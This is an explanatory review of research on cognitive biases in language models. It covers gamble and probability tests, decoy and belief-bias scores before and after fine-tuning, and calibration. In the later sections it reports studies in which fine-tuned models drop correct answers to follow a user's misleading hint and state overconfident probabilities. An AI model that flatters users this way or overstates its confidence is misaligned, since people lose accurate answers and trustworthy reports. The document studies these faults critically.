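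But Kahneman and Tversky (1979) pointed out in *Prospect Theory* that there is an economic reason to pay more when there are four bullets, since the player will probably die and would then have little use for the money.

Suppose a player values being alive with all their savings at 100 points, being alive with nothing at 60, and being dead at 0. With four bullets, the chance of survival is one in three, so the player's prospects are worth 33.3 points. Removing a bullet raises the chance to one in two. The player should be willing to pay up to 33.3 points' worth of money for this, because life with the remaining money would be worth 66.7 points, and half of that is 33.3.

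With one bullet, the chance of survival is five in six, so the player's prospects are worth 83.3 points. Removing the bullet makes survival certain, so the player should pay until life with the remaining money is worth 83.3 points, a loss of only 16.7 points. The player should therefore pay more to go from four bullets to three.

Equal payment is right for someone who values a dollar equally whether they live or die, perhaps because their children would inherit it. It can also be right for someone who would give up everything they own in both cases. Other rational people may pay different amounts in the two cases.

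In June 2023, both GPT models favoured paying more to remove the last bullet, as people do, although they sometimes declined to state a preference. In the early round, ChatGPT gave this answer in seven of ten conversations and the opposite answer in three. The economic argument supports the opposite answer, but ChatGPT gave the wrong reason for it, typically claiming that going from four bullets to three reduces the risk by more than going from one to zero, when the reductions are equal. Replacing the norm therefore does little to improve ChatGPT's record on the original question.

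It makes more difference in the inventory version, where a product needs parts from two suppliers. Supplier X has a two-thirds chance of being late and Supplier Y a one-sixth chance. The manager can reduce X's chance to a half or Y's to zero. If the two suppliers' delays are independent, these are the chances that both deliver on time:

| Action | Calculation | Chance that both are on time |
|---|---|---|
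| Do nothing | 1/3 × 5/6 | 27.8% |
| Improve X | 1/2 × 5/6 | 41.7% |
| Improve Y | 1/3 × 1 | 33.3% |

Improving X raises the chance by 13.9 percentage points and improving Y raises it by only 5.6, so the manager should pay more to improve X. GPT-4 correctly preferred this, although it may not have calculated the answer. Chen and colleagues counted its preference as probability weighting.

In the operations version, a repair company sends one of six technicians at random, and the manager can pay to train an inexperienced one. An inexperienced technician has a 50% chance of causing a long delay. Reducing their number from four to three lowers the overall chance of a long delay by about 8.3 percentage points, and so does reducing it from one to zero. The two reductions are therefore worth the same payment, but GPT-4 still preferred to go from four to three. Of the three versions of this test,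 one has a disputed norm, one had a correct answer scored as a bias, and this one appears to show a real error.

The ambiguity question in *Behavioral Economics of AI* has a similar problem. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 balls in unknown proportions. The model chooses an urn twice, first to win $20 if the ball drawn is red and then to win $20 if it is black. All four large recent models chose the known urn both times in every run, which the study classifies as human-like and irrational. But a model that thinks red and black are equally likely in the unknown urn has no reason to prefer either urn. The prompt doesn't allow it to answer that it is indifferent, and choosing the known urn twice doesn't lower its expected winnings. Without this question, GPT-4 would have given mostly human-like answers to two of five preference questions instead of three of six.

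Poor norms therefore exaggerate the gap but don't fully explain it. Leading models still failed the problems about the two calculator purchases and the choice between $100 and $110, where the norm of treating equivalent situations alike is reasonable.

Even with a good norm, a less biased model may not make better decisions. In *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) question the assumption that biases are always harmful. People prefer a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% death rate, although the two are equally effective. Dentella and colleagues argue that a doctor who knows the alternatives might have good reason to choose the more positive description, because it can help a patient decide.

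They also say that removing a bias does not make a model neutral. Suppose a self-driving car is about to hit three pedestrians and could turn and hit one instead. A car with a bias towards inaction will carry straight on, while a car without it may turn, and neither choice is neutral. Someone has to decide which outcome is better before saying that the bias needs correcting. One policy would be to remove every bias, and another would be to keep those that work well in practice, but people in different cultures and circumstances may disagree about what counts as working well.

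This argument is much stronger for judgement tasks than for calculations. Nobody benefits when a patient is told that the chance of disease is 95% when it is 2%. The treatment example also has limited relevance to chatbots. The doctor chooses a description for a reason, but a user who types "deaths" instead of "survivors" usually has no reason for the choice, so the chatbot's advice should not change. Dentella and colleagues also offer no experiment in which a more biased model made better decisions.

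A low bias score is a limited achievement. A model that always picks the certain option will pass every framing test because its choice never changes, but it will also turn down gambles that almost anyone should accept.

### Having a correct answer or looking like a calculation?

Wason's cards and the coin tosses have clear norms, and GPT-4 failed both in June 2023. Bini and colleagues tested the same rules in 2024 with different results:

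| Rule | GPT-4 in Chen and colleagues' study | GPT-4 in Bini and colleagues' study |
|---|---|---|
| Two things can't be more probable together than either one alone | Mostly wrong when ranking eight statements about Linda | Always right when choosing between two |
| A rule needs checking where it could fail | Usual human error on the four cards | Always right on the same four cards |
| Coin tosses are independent | Switched too often when inventing 50 tosses | Always right about the chance of tails after a head |

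The contrast is clearest in the coin tosses, where GPT-4 could say that the chance of tails was 50% after a head but did not follow that rule when it made up a series. Stating the probability is a simple calculation, but to invent a random series, the model would have to give heads and tails equal probabilities at every step, whatever came before. Its training text probably contains many "random" series that people made up, and these switch between heads and tails too often. ChatGPT had done better on average in the early round, with a correlation of −0.03 across ten series, but three of the ten switched significantly too often and one too rarely.

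The shorter version of the Linda problem puts "bank teller" right next to "bank teller and active in the feminist movement", which makes it easier to see that the first group contains the second. The eight-statement version has another description between them and five more before them. The newer prompt also had the model say whether its reasoning was intuitive or based on "analytical thinking and calculations", which may have suggested that a calculation was possible.

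The card task is harder to explain because the wording of the problem was the same in both studies. The newer prompt included a request for a short explanation, but the answer template put the choice first, so GPT-4 would normally have chosen its cards before explaining them. OpenAI may have improved GPT-4 between the studies, or the prompt's mention of calculations may have helped. That mention did not help every model, since Llama 3 70B made the usual human error 76% of the time with the same prompt.

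These results fit whether a problem looks like a calculation better than whether it has a correct answer. The models' descriptions of their own reasoning also fit this pattern. On preference questions, answers that a model labelled analytical were 40 percentage points more likely to be rational than those it labelled intuitive. This is only a correlation, and the model labelled its answer after choosing it, so it may have been describing the answer instead of how it reached it.

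A model can recognise that a question needs a calculation and still pick the wrong one. In another of Bini and colleagues' questions, a small urn holds 10 beads and a large one holds 100, with the same percentages of red and green. You draw either 9 times from the small urn or 15 times from the large one, replacing the bead each time, and then guess which colour is more common. The large urn is better because it allows more draws, and the number of beads in the urn makes no difference because each bead goes back. If 60% of the beads are red, most of the draws will be red about 79% of the time with 15 draws and 73% with 9. GPT-4 chose the small urn in all 100 runs, as people tend to. The answer can be calculated, but it is easy to be misled by comparing 9 draws from 10 beads with 15 draws from 100.

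Extra information about the mathematics can even make a model less accurate. In a forecasting task, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro saw a graph of 40 past values and predicted the next ones. Each value followed the equation

x(t) = μ + ρ × x(t − 1) + random noise,

where ρ is the share of one value that carries over to the next. People tend to forecast as if ρ were higher than it is. The three models' forecasts for the next value were close to the correct ones when the prompt said only that the process was stable and random. When it described the equation, their forecasts showed the human bias. The description quoted in the study says that ρ lies between 0 and 1 but gives no value, so the models still had to estimate it from the graph. Their forecasts five steps ahead were also biased, even without the equation.

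Giving models a procedure for answering preference questions did not help either. Bini and colleagues told models to think of themselves as rational investors, which raised the share of rational answers to these questions by about 4 percentage points. For three questions about gambles, they then added a four-step method: list the possible outcomes, work out the utility of each, multiply by the probabilities and add up the results. This produced no clear further improvement. Adding a summary of prospect theory and telling the models to avoid the mistakes it describes lowered the share of rational answers by 29 points. The summary may have steered the models toward what people usually choose.

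The newsvendor formula, which removed most of GPT-4's error in ordering stock, turns prices and demand into a single best order. The four-step method requires a utility for each outcome, but the prompt specified only that each extra dollar should matter less than the one before. Many sets of utilities meet that condition, and they can lead to different choices. So someone has to decide how much the user values the money before a model can calculate which gamble the user should take.

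## Do the biases come from pretraining or from fine-tuning?

Both pretraining and fine-tuning appear to contribute. Several biases are weak or absent in base models but clear after fine-tuning, so fine-tuning seems to bring them out. But when researchers fine-tuned two different base models on the same instructions, the resulting biases depended more on the base model than on the instructions. Most of this evidence comes from small open models, because OpenAI did not release the base version of GPT-4. Some base models may also look unbiased only because they could not do the tests.

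### Three biases before and after tuning

The certainty test with scaled-down gambles comes from *Instructed to Bias*, in which Itzhak and colleagues compared base models with their fine-tuned versions. They also tested the decoy effect and belief bias.

The decoy effect is a change in preference between two options when someone adds a third that nobody should choose. In one prompt, one phone costs $130 and has a quality rating of 40, while another costs $350 and has a rating of 60. Either choice is reasonable. The treatment prompt adds a decoy that is worse than one of these phones on both price and quality, but not worse than the other on both, such as a phone that costs more than $350 and has a rating of 50. People who see such a decoy tend to shift towards the phone that is better on both, here the $350 one.

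Belief bias means judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. "All diamonds are gems, and some gems are transparent, so some diamonds are transparent" is invalid, because the transparent gems might all be other stones. People tend to accept it because the conclusion is true. The control prompts use invented words such as "zint" and "thade", so their conclusions are neither believable nor unbelievable. The bias score is a model's accuracy when valid arguments have believable conclusions and invalid ones have unbelievable conclusions, minus its accuracy when the words are invented.

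| Bias | GPT-3 base | text-davinci-003 | T5 base | Flan-T5 | Mistral base | Mistral-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy favouring the dearer option | −0.15 | −0.02 | 0.02 | −0.18 | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| Decoy favouring the cheaper option | −0.17 | 0.08 | −0.15 | 0.20 | −0.05 | −0.03 |
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.00 | 0.21 | −0.03 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
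| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.04 | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.31 |

Belief bias rose clearly in all three families. The certainty effect rose clearly in GPT-3 and Mistral, but its rise in T5 was small enough to be due to chance. The decoy results are mixed. Flan-T5 scored −0.18 because it chose the more expensive option almost every time even without a decoy, which left little room for an increase.

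The best evidence on instruction tuning comes from Flan-T5 and Mistral-Instruct, which differ from their base models only in having been instruction-tuned. The evidence on RLHF is weaker. OpenAI's text-davinci-002, which had instruction tuning but no RLHF, scored 0.24 for the certainty effect, while text-davinci-003, which had both, scored 0.67. Something other than RLHF could explain the increase, because OpenAI has not published exactly how the two models differ.

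### Could the base models do the tests?

GPT-3's base version chose the last option in the decoy test almost every time, whatever the options were. The researchers used every possible order, so the option that the decoy should favour came last in half of the control prompts, which had two options, and in a third of the treatment prompts, which had three. A model that always picks the last option will therefore score

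1/3 − 1/2 = −0.17.

All five of GPT-3's scores are about what a model would get if its answers had nothing to do with the content of the questions, so they don't show that pretraining left GPT-3 free of bias. Two of the scores were −0.17 and −0.15. On the other tests, such a model would score zero, and GPT-3 scored 0.00, 0.00 and 0.04.

Mistral's results are a more direct reason to doubt that the preference for certainty comes from fine-tuning. As with GPT-4, the researchers showed the base model examples of unrelated choices before some of the certainty questions. The base model's certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the same as Mistral-Instruct's score without examples. The examples did not involve gambles, so they are unlikely to have taught the model to prefer certainty. They probably showed it how to answer, which revealed a preference it already had from pretraining. The other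 base models still had low scores after seeing examples, so this explanation may not apply to them.

In the belief-bias test, accuracy on the logic questions and belief bias both increased across the three GPT-3 models. A model has to be able to follow an argument before a believable conclusion can distort its judgement of it. But GPT-4 had 84% accuracy and less belief bias than text-davinci-003, so greater ability does not have to bring more bias.

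### Moral judgements

Cheung and colleagues' fourth study compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to look for the source of the omission and yes–no biases. Dolan reports that the chatbot version showed both biases strongly, while the base model and Centaur, a version researchers had fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments, showed neither.

Centaur shows that fine-tuning does not always produce these biases, so the content of the training must matter. Its lack of bias is also less likely to come from an inability to do the test, since it had learned from experiments of this kind. But Centaur can't show what the base model would do if it understood the dilemmas. Training on the choices of people, who don't have the yes–no bias, might have removed a tendency that was already there. The base model's result is harder to interpret, because a model that answers "yes" half the time, whatever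 the question, will show no lean towards inaction or towards "no".

A similar change occurs with the Knobe effect. People are more likely to call a side effect intentional if it is harmful than if it is helpful, even when the person who caused it didn't care either way. Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025), in *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, gave 80 scenarios to the base and fine-tuned versions of three open models. In one, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing that it will kill babies and not caring. The models rated how intentional each outcome was on a scale from 0 to 10.

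| Model | Harmful and helpful outcomes, base | Gap | Harmful and helpful outcomes, fine-tuned | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.59, 5.35 | 0.24 | 8.15, 6.55 | 1.60 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.61, 3.55 | 0.06 | 8.06, 6.39 | 1.67 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.76, 4.25 | 0.51 | 9.92, 6.09 | 3.83 |

In an earlier study with some of the same scenarios, people showed a gap of 3.15 points. Fine-tuning therefore brought the models' gaps closer to the human one, and Gemma's slightly exceeded it. In a larger version of Gemma, the gap grew from 0.39 to 6.07, almost twice the human figure.

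The base models' ratings stayed near or below the middle of the scale, even when the outcome was the death of babies. The ratings may reflect a lack of preference, or they may have had little connection to the story.

Raimondi and colleagues also replaced the fine-tuned model's internal activity at one layer with the base model's activity for the same prompt. With the best choice of layer, the gap fell to zero in Llama and Mistral and to 0.03 in Gemma. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning puts the bias in particular layers. But the gap could also shrink because the base model's activity barely distinguishes harm from help, so putting it into the fine-tuned model removes the information that later layers need to tell them apart. The models' scores on general tests changed little, but those tests don't require this distinction.

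### Confidence before and after RLHF

Tests of GPT-4 give direct evidence about where overconfidence comes from. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, for example if about 80% of the answers it gives an 80% probability are right. OpenAI's 2023 technical report found that GPT-4 was well calibrated before RLHF and less so afterwards. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites several other studies in which fine-tuning made calibration worse. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), this can happen even when accuracy improves.

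Researchers usually measure the problem with the expected calibration error. They sort answers into groups by confidence, find the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the differences according to the size of the groups. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 70% of them right, and gives 40 answers with 60% confidence and gets 55% right. Its error is

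0.6 × |0.90 − 0.70| + 0.4 × |0.60 − 0.55| = 0.14.

*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) compares base and fine-tuned models on 22,267 factual questions. Calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, rose after fine-tuning from 0.018 to 0.262 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.017 to 0.264 in Mistral Nemo 12B. The base models gave a wrong answer with high confidence on at most 0.5% of the questions. These results are much better evidence about base models than a score near zero on a bias test, because a model that answers erratically can't match its confidence to its accuracy so closely.

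The way models learn suggests why calibration suffers. In pretraining, a model's penalty for each token is −ln(q), where q is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If "yes" comes next 70% of the time in some context, and the model gives "yes" a probability of q, its average penalty is

−0.7 × ln(q) − 0.3 × ln(1 − q).

In pretraining, if a word comes next 70% of the time, the model's average penalty is lowest when it gives that word a probability of 0.7, so the model does best by giving accurate probabilities. Instruction tuning applies the same penalty to example responses. Training on preferences aims to make the preferred response more likely and doesn't reward accurate probabilities.

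*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of one Mistral model. The base model and a version with only instruction tuning were fairly well calibrated. A version with further training on pairs of better and worse responses, called preference training, was much less well calibrated. This suggests that preference training caused the poor calibration, at least in that model. But *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* describes an analysis by Zhu and colleagues that found the main causes were instruction tuning and AI-generated training data, so the stages may contribute differently in different models.

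Fine-tuning seems to make a model overconfident without destroying the information its confidence is based on. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) reports that rescaling GPT-4o's probabilities, using a base version of Google's Gemma 3 as a guide, cut its calibration error from 21% to 7%.

These studies measure the probabilities that a model assigns to its answers. Chen and colleagues instead asked ChatGPT to state its confidence, which it often put at 100%. Fine-tuned models' stated confidence tends to be better calibrated than their probabilities. The change in GPT-4 therefore makes it plausible that fine-tuning caused ChatGPT's overconfident statements, but does not prove it.

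### Misleading hints

In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a misleading hint makes a model abandon a right answer. They gave the base and fine-tuned versions of five open models multiple-choice questions with and without one of seven kinds of hint. For example, the user might say "I've grown to believe that C is the answer" when C is wrong. Other prompts contained an irrelevant fact, examples with wrong answers, or a fake earlier reply in which the model had chosen the wrong option.

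The researchers counted only questions that the model answered correctly without the hint. If it then chose the option that the hint pointed to, it had switched. If it kept the right answer, it had resisted. This table gives switches as a share of the two combined:

| Model | Base | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 of 3,173 (0.3%) | 5,953 of 12,686 (47%) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62 of 3,987 (1.6%) | 5,222 of 16,458 (32%) |
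| Mistral 7B | 95 of 1,437 (6.6%) | 5,626 of 11,290 (50%) |
| OLMo 2 7B | 280 of 3,707 (7.6%) | 7,146 of 11,046 (65%) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5,580 of 10,248 (54%) | 3,677 of 15,583 (24%) |

Gupta and colleagues compare raw counts of switches, which exaggerates the contrast because the base models had far fewer usable cases. The share of usable cases with a switch still differs greatly in four of the five families.

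A habit of always giving the same letter could explain the low figures for base models. A model that always answers "A" is right whenever A is correct, with or without a hint, and never switches. Random guessing can't explain the figures, because a guessing model would choose the hinted option about as often as the right one and so switch in about half of these cases. Some results suggest that the base models did repeat one letter. On one of the seven tests, the base versions of Llama, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo each had exactly 81 usable cases and no switches, which would be a strange coincidence unless all four gave the same letter throughout.

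The base version of Qwen differed from the other base models in having many more usable cases and in following the hints more often than its own fine-tuned version. Gupta and colleagues point out that Qwen's developers had used earlier chatbot models to filter its pretraining text and to write some of it. Qwen may therefore have learned a chatbot's habits before any fine-tuning. It may also have understood the format better than the other base models, which would have allowed the hints to affect its answers.

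The researchers tested OLMo 2 after each stage of its training. This time they measured the switching rate as a share of all questions the model had answered correctly without a hint. The rate rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after instruction tuning, the largest change between any two stages. Instruction tuning came before any training on preferences, so at least in this model, the tendency to follow hints appeared without training on human ratings.

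Gupta and colleagues also looked for traces of the tendency in the four base models that rarely switched, by trying to predict from each model's internal activity which questions would make its fine-tuned version switch. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, their predictions scored 0.70 when the user suggested an answer and 0.54 with the suggestion removed. For five other kinds of hint, the scores were 0.54 with the hint and 0.52 without it. Pretraining may therefore prepare a model to respond to a user's opinion, but there is little sign that it does so for the other hints.

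### Swapping the instructions

Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning shows what changed, but not why one fine-tuned model differs from another. Itzhak and colleagues studied that question in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, using a method they call cross-tuning.

The researchers began with two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, whose fine-tuned versions had different biases. Fine-tuning had lowered the certainty score from 0.00 to −0.13 in OLMo and raised it from 0.09 to 0.17 in T5. OLMo's fine-tuning instructions came from Tulu-2, a collection of conversations between users and assistants, and T5's came from Flan, which covers more than 1,000 language tasks. Either the base models or the instructions could have caused the difference in bias.

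The researchers then fine-tuned each base model separately on each collection, which gave four models. The two models trained on Flan should show similar biases if the instructions determine them, while the two versions of OLMo should if pretraining does.

Chance also affects fine-tuning, because a number called the random seed determines the order of the training examples and the starting values of some of the model's weights. The researchers used three seeds for each combination, making 12 new models. For some biases, the seed changed the score a lot. OLMo's certainty score after training on Tulu-2 was −0.15, −0.02 or 0.16, depending only on the seed. The average was about zero, so the original score of −0.13 is weak evidence that fine-tuning on these instructions reverses the certainty effect.

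These are the averages over three seeds for two of the biases:

| Base model | Instructions | Certainty effect | Belief bias, valid arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | Tulu-2 | 0.00 | −0.20 |
| OLMo | Flan | −0.07 | −0.23 |
| T5 | Tulu-2 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| T5 | Flan | 0.12 | 0.10 |

Belief bias gives the clearest result. Changing the base model moved the score by about 0.3, while changing the fine-tuning instructions moved it by no more than 0.03. All six OLMo models had negative scores, and all six T5 models had positive ones.

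The researchers gave each model a bias vector, which is a list of its scores on 32 biases. Thirty of the biases came from Malberg and colleagues' tests, and the other two were the certainty effect and belief bias. Models with similar scores have vectors that are close together. The researchers compared two ways of grouping the models, by base model and by the instructions used in fine-tuning, to see which put models with similar vectors together.

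They measured this with the silhouette score. For each model, let a be its average distance from the others in its own group and b its average distance from the models in the other group. The model's score is

(b − a) ÷ (the larger of a and b),

and the silhouette score is the average over all the models. It is close to 1 if the groups are compact and far apart, and close to 0 if they overlap.

Grouping by base model gave a silhouette score of 0.104, compared with 0.028 for grouping by instructions and 0.014 for random groups. Only the grouping by base model was statistically significant. These scores suggest that pretraining has the stronger influence, but even 0.104 is low. Models with the same base were 1.18 apart on average, only about 11% closer than models with different bases, which were 1.33 apart. Much of the variation came from something other than the base model or the instructions.

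A more detailed comparison used separate scores for each of the 200 scenarios behind most of the biases. Both groupings were then significant, with 0.066 for base models and 0.034 for instructions, so the instructions also had an effect, though a weaker one. The order was the same in six models that other teams had made from Llama 2 and Mistral, with 0.096 for base models and 0.014 for instructions.

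In this experiment, "pretraining" covers a model's size and design as well as the text it learned from. OLMo and T5 differ in all three, and any of them could affect their biases. To save computing power, the researchers trained a relatively small set of added weights instead of the whole network, and used 350,000 of Flan's 15 million examples. This lighter training may leave more of the base model's behavior in place. The Llama 2 and Mistral models partly address this concern, because their makers had fine-tuned the whole network.

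### Do the findings conflict?

A bias can first appear during fine-tuning even when the base model determines its pattern. Belief bias in OLMo and T5 is an example. On valid arguments, the base models scored 0.04 and −0.03, so neither had a noticeable bias. After fine-tuning on either set of instructions, OLMo's score was negative and T5's was positive, so the base model determined the direction of the bias.

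The studies also cover different biases and different kinds of training. The cross-tuning experiment used instruction tuning without RLHF, so it doesn't measure how much human ratings affect a model. It also compared two collections, Flan and Tulu-2, that both teach a model to follow instructions. The versions of Llama 3.1 in Cheung and colleagues' study differed much more in their training. One was trained to be a chatbot and the other was trained on data from psychology experiments, and only the chatbot had the omission and yes–no biases. The choice of fine-tuning data may therefore matter a great deal when the options differ this much, even if it seems unimportant between Flan and Tulu-2.

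Some of the disagreement would disappear if base models already had the biases but could not express them, as Mistral's result with the unrelated examples suggests. This explanation fits the certainty effect in Mistral and may fit the Knobe effect. It does not fit overconfidence, because the base models' confidence was accurate rather than erratic, so fine-tuning does seem to cause that bias.

### Could human ratings produce the biases?

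According to 404 Media, Cheung and colleagues warn in their paper that the intuitions of laypeople and developers "can be a bad guide to moral AI". People who rate advice on a moral dilemma may prefer a cautious answer because recommending action seems more likely to do harm. Raters may also prefer a confident tone when they can't check whether an answer is correct.

Even a mild preference could have a large effect. In a common form of RLHF, the model that predicts the raters' choices gives each response a score, called a reward. If raters prefer a cautious response to a bold one 60% of the time, the difference in reward is ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.41. Training then raises the reward but penalises the chatbot for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. If β is the strength of that penalty, the best possible solution multiplies the earlier odds of the cautious response by

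e^(0.41 ÷ β).

If β is 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of about 58. A model that gave the cautious response half the time would then give it about 98% of the time. Training normally stops before the best possible solution, so the real change would be smaller. A chatbot could still end up with a stronger bias than the people who rated it.

Raters would also find it hard to notice the problem. "No" may look like a sensible answer to either "Should I tell my friend?" or "Should I keep quiet?", and only someone who sees both answers can spot the contradiction. Maximilian Maier, who worked on the study, told Dolan that rating responses is not enough to find such biases, and that developers should test for inconsistency using methods from cognitive psychology.

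A preference for caution doesn't explain the yes–no bias, however, because answering "no" to "Should I keep quiet?" means acting. The bias might come from training chatbots to refuse harmful requests, which could teach them a general habit of saying "no". The examples used in instruction tuning could teach the same habit without any ratings.

Researchers have tested more of this account for confidence than for caution:

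| Step | Caution and answering "no" | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Raters or the reward model favour it | Apparently untested in moral dilemmas | Earlier research blames biased rewards |
| It increases after fine-tuning | Yes, in Llama 3.1 | Yes, in GPT-4 and several open models |
| Preference training is the stage responsible | Apparently untested | Yes in one Mistral model, but other studies also blame instruction tuning |
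| Changing the rewards reduces it | Apparently untested | Researchers have tried rewards that take confidence into account |

*BaseCal* (2026) lists the research on biased rewards alongside other proposed causes of overconfidence, such as preference training that makes a model concentrate on a few favoured responses and fine-tuning that repeats material from pretraining. Ordinary test scores may also contribute. Most tests give no marks for a wrong answer or for "I don't know", so a model that guesses among four options scores a quarter of a mark more on average than one that admits ignorance. A developer who trains for high scores will therefore encourage confident guessing, even if no human rater prefers it.

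Most of the explanation for omission bias is still a guess. Lee and colleagues did not test how the bias changes during instruction tuning or RLHF, and they name this as a next step.

### How could researchers separate the explanations?

The most informative experiment would control both pretraining and fine-tuning. Researchers could pretrain several models of the same size and design on different collections of text, then give each one the same instruction tuning. They could then train copies of each model on different preferences about moral dilemmas. The preferred responses would recommend inaction in one training set and action in another, and in a third the preference would not depend on which of the two a response recommended. The responses in each pair should be equally long, polite and confident, so that the models could not learn to prefer one of those qualities instead.

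If ratings cause omission bias, it should grow in the models that learned to prefer inaction and reverse in those that learned to prefer action, whatever text they were pretrained on. If pretraining determines the bias's direction, models with the same base should keep similar biases under all three sets of preferences. A bias that appears after instruction tuning but before any preference training would suggest that the example responses caused it. The experiment would need several random seeds at each stage, because OLMo's certainty score changed sign between seeds.

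The researchers would also have to check that the base models can do the tests. They could show each model the answer format with unrelated examples, as Itzhak and colleagues did, and include some easy questions, such as a choice between a certain $3,000 and a certain $4,000. If a base model fails those, its score on the certainty effect has no clear meaning. For moral dilemmas, the researchers would need to include a reversed version of each question to separate a tendency to choose inaction from a tendency to answer "no".

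Itzhak and colleagues ruled out pretraining several models because it is expensive. A cheaper experiment could use existing open models and vary only the preference ratings, which would test the effect of the ratings but not of the pretraining text. Neither experiment would show directly where ChatGPT's biases came from. To show that, OpenAI would have to test its own models for these biases after each stage of training, as it did for GPT-4's calibration.
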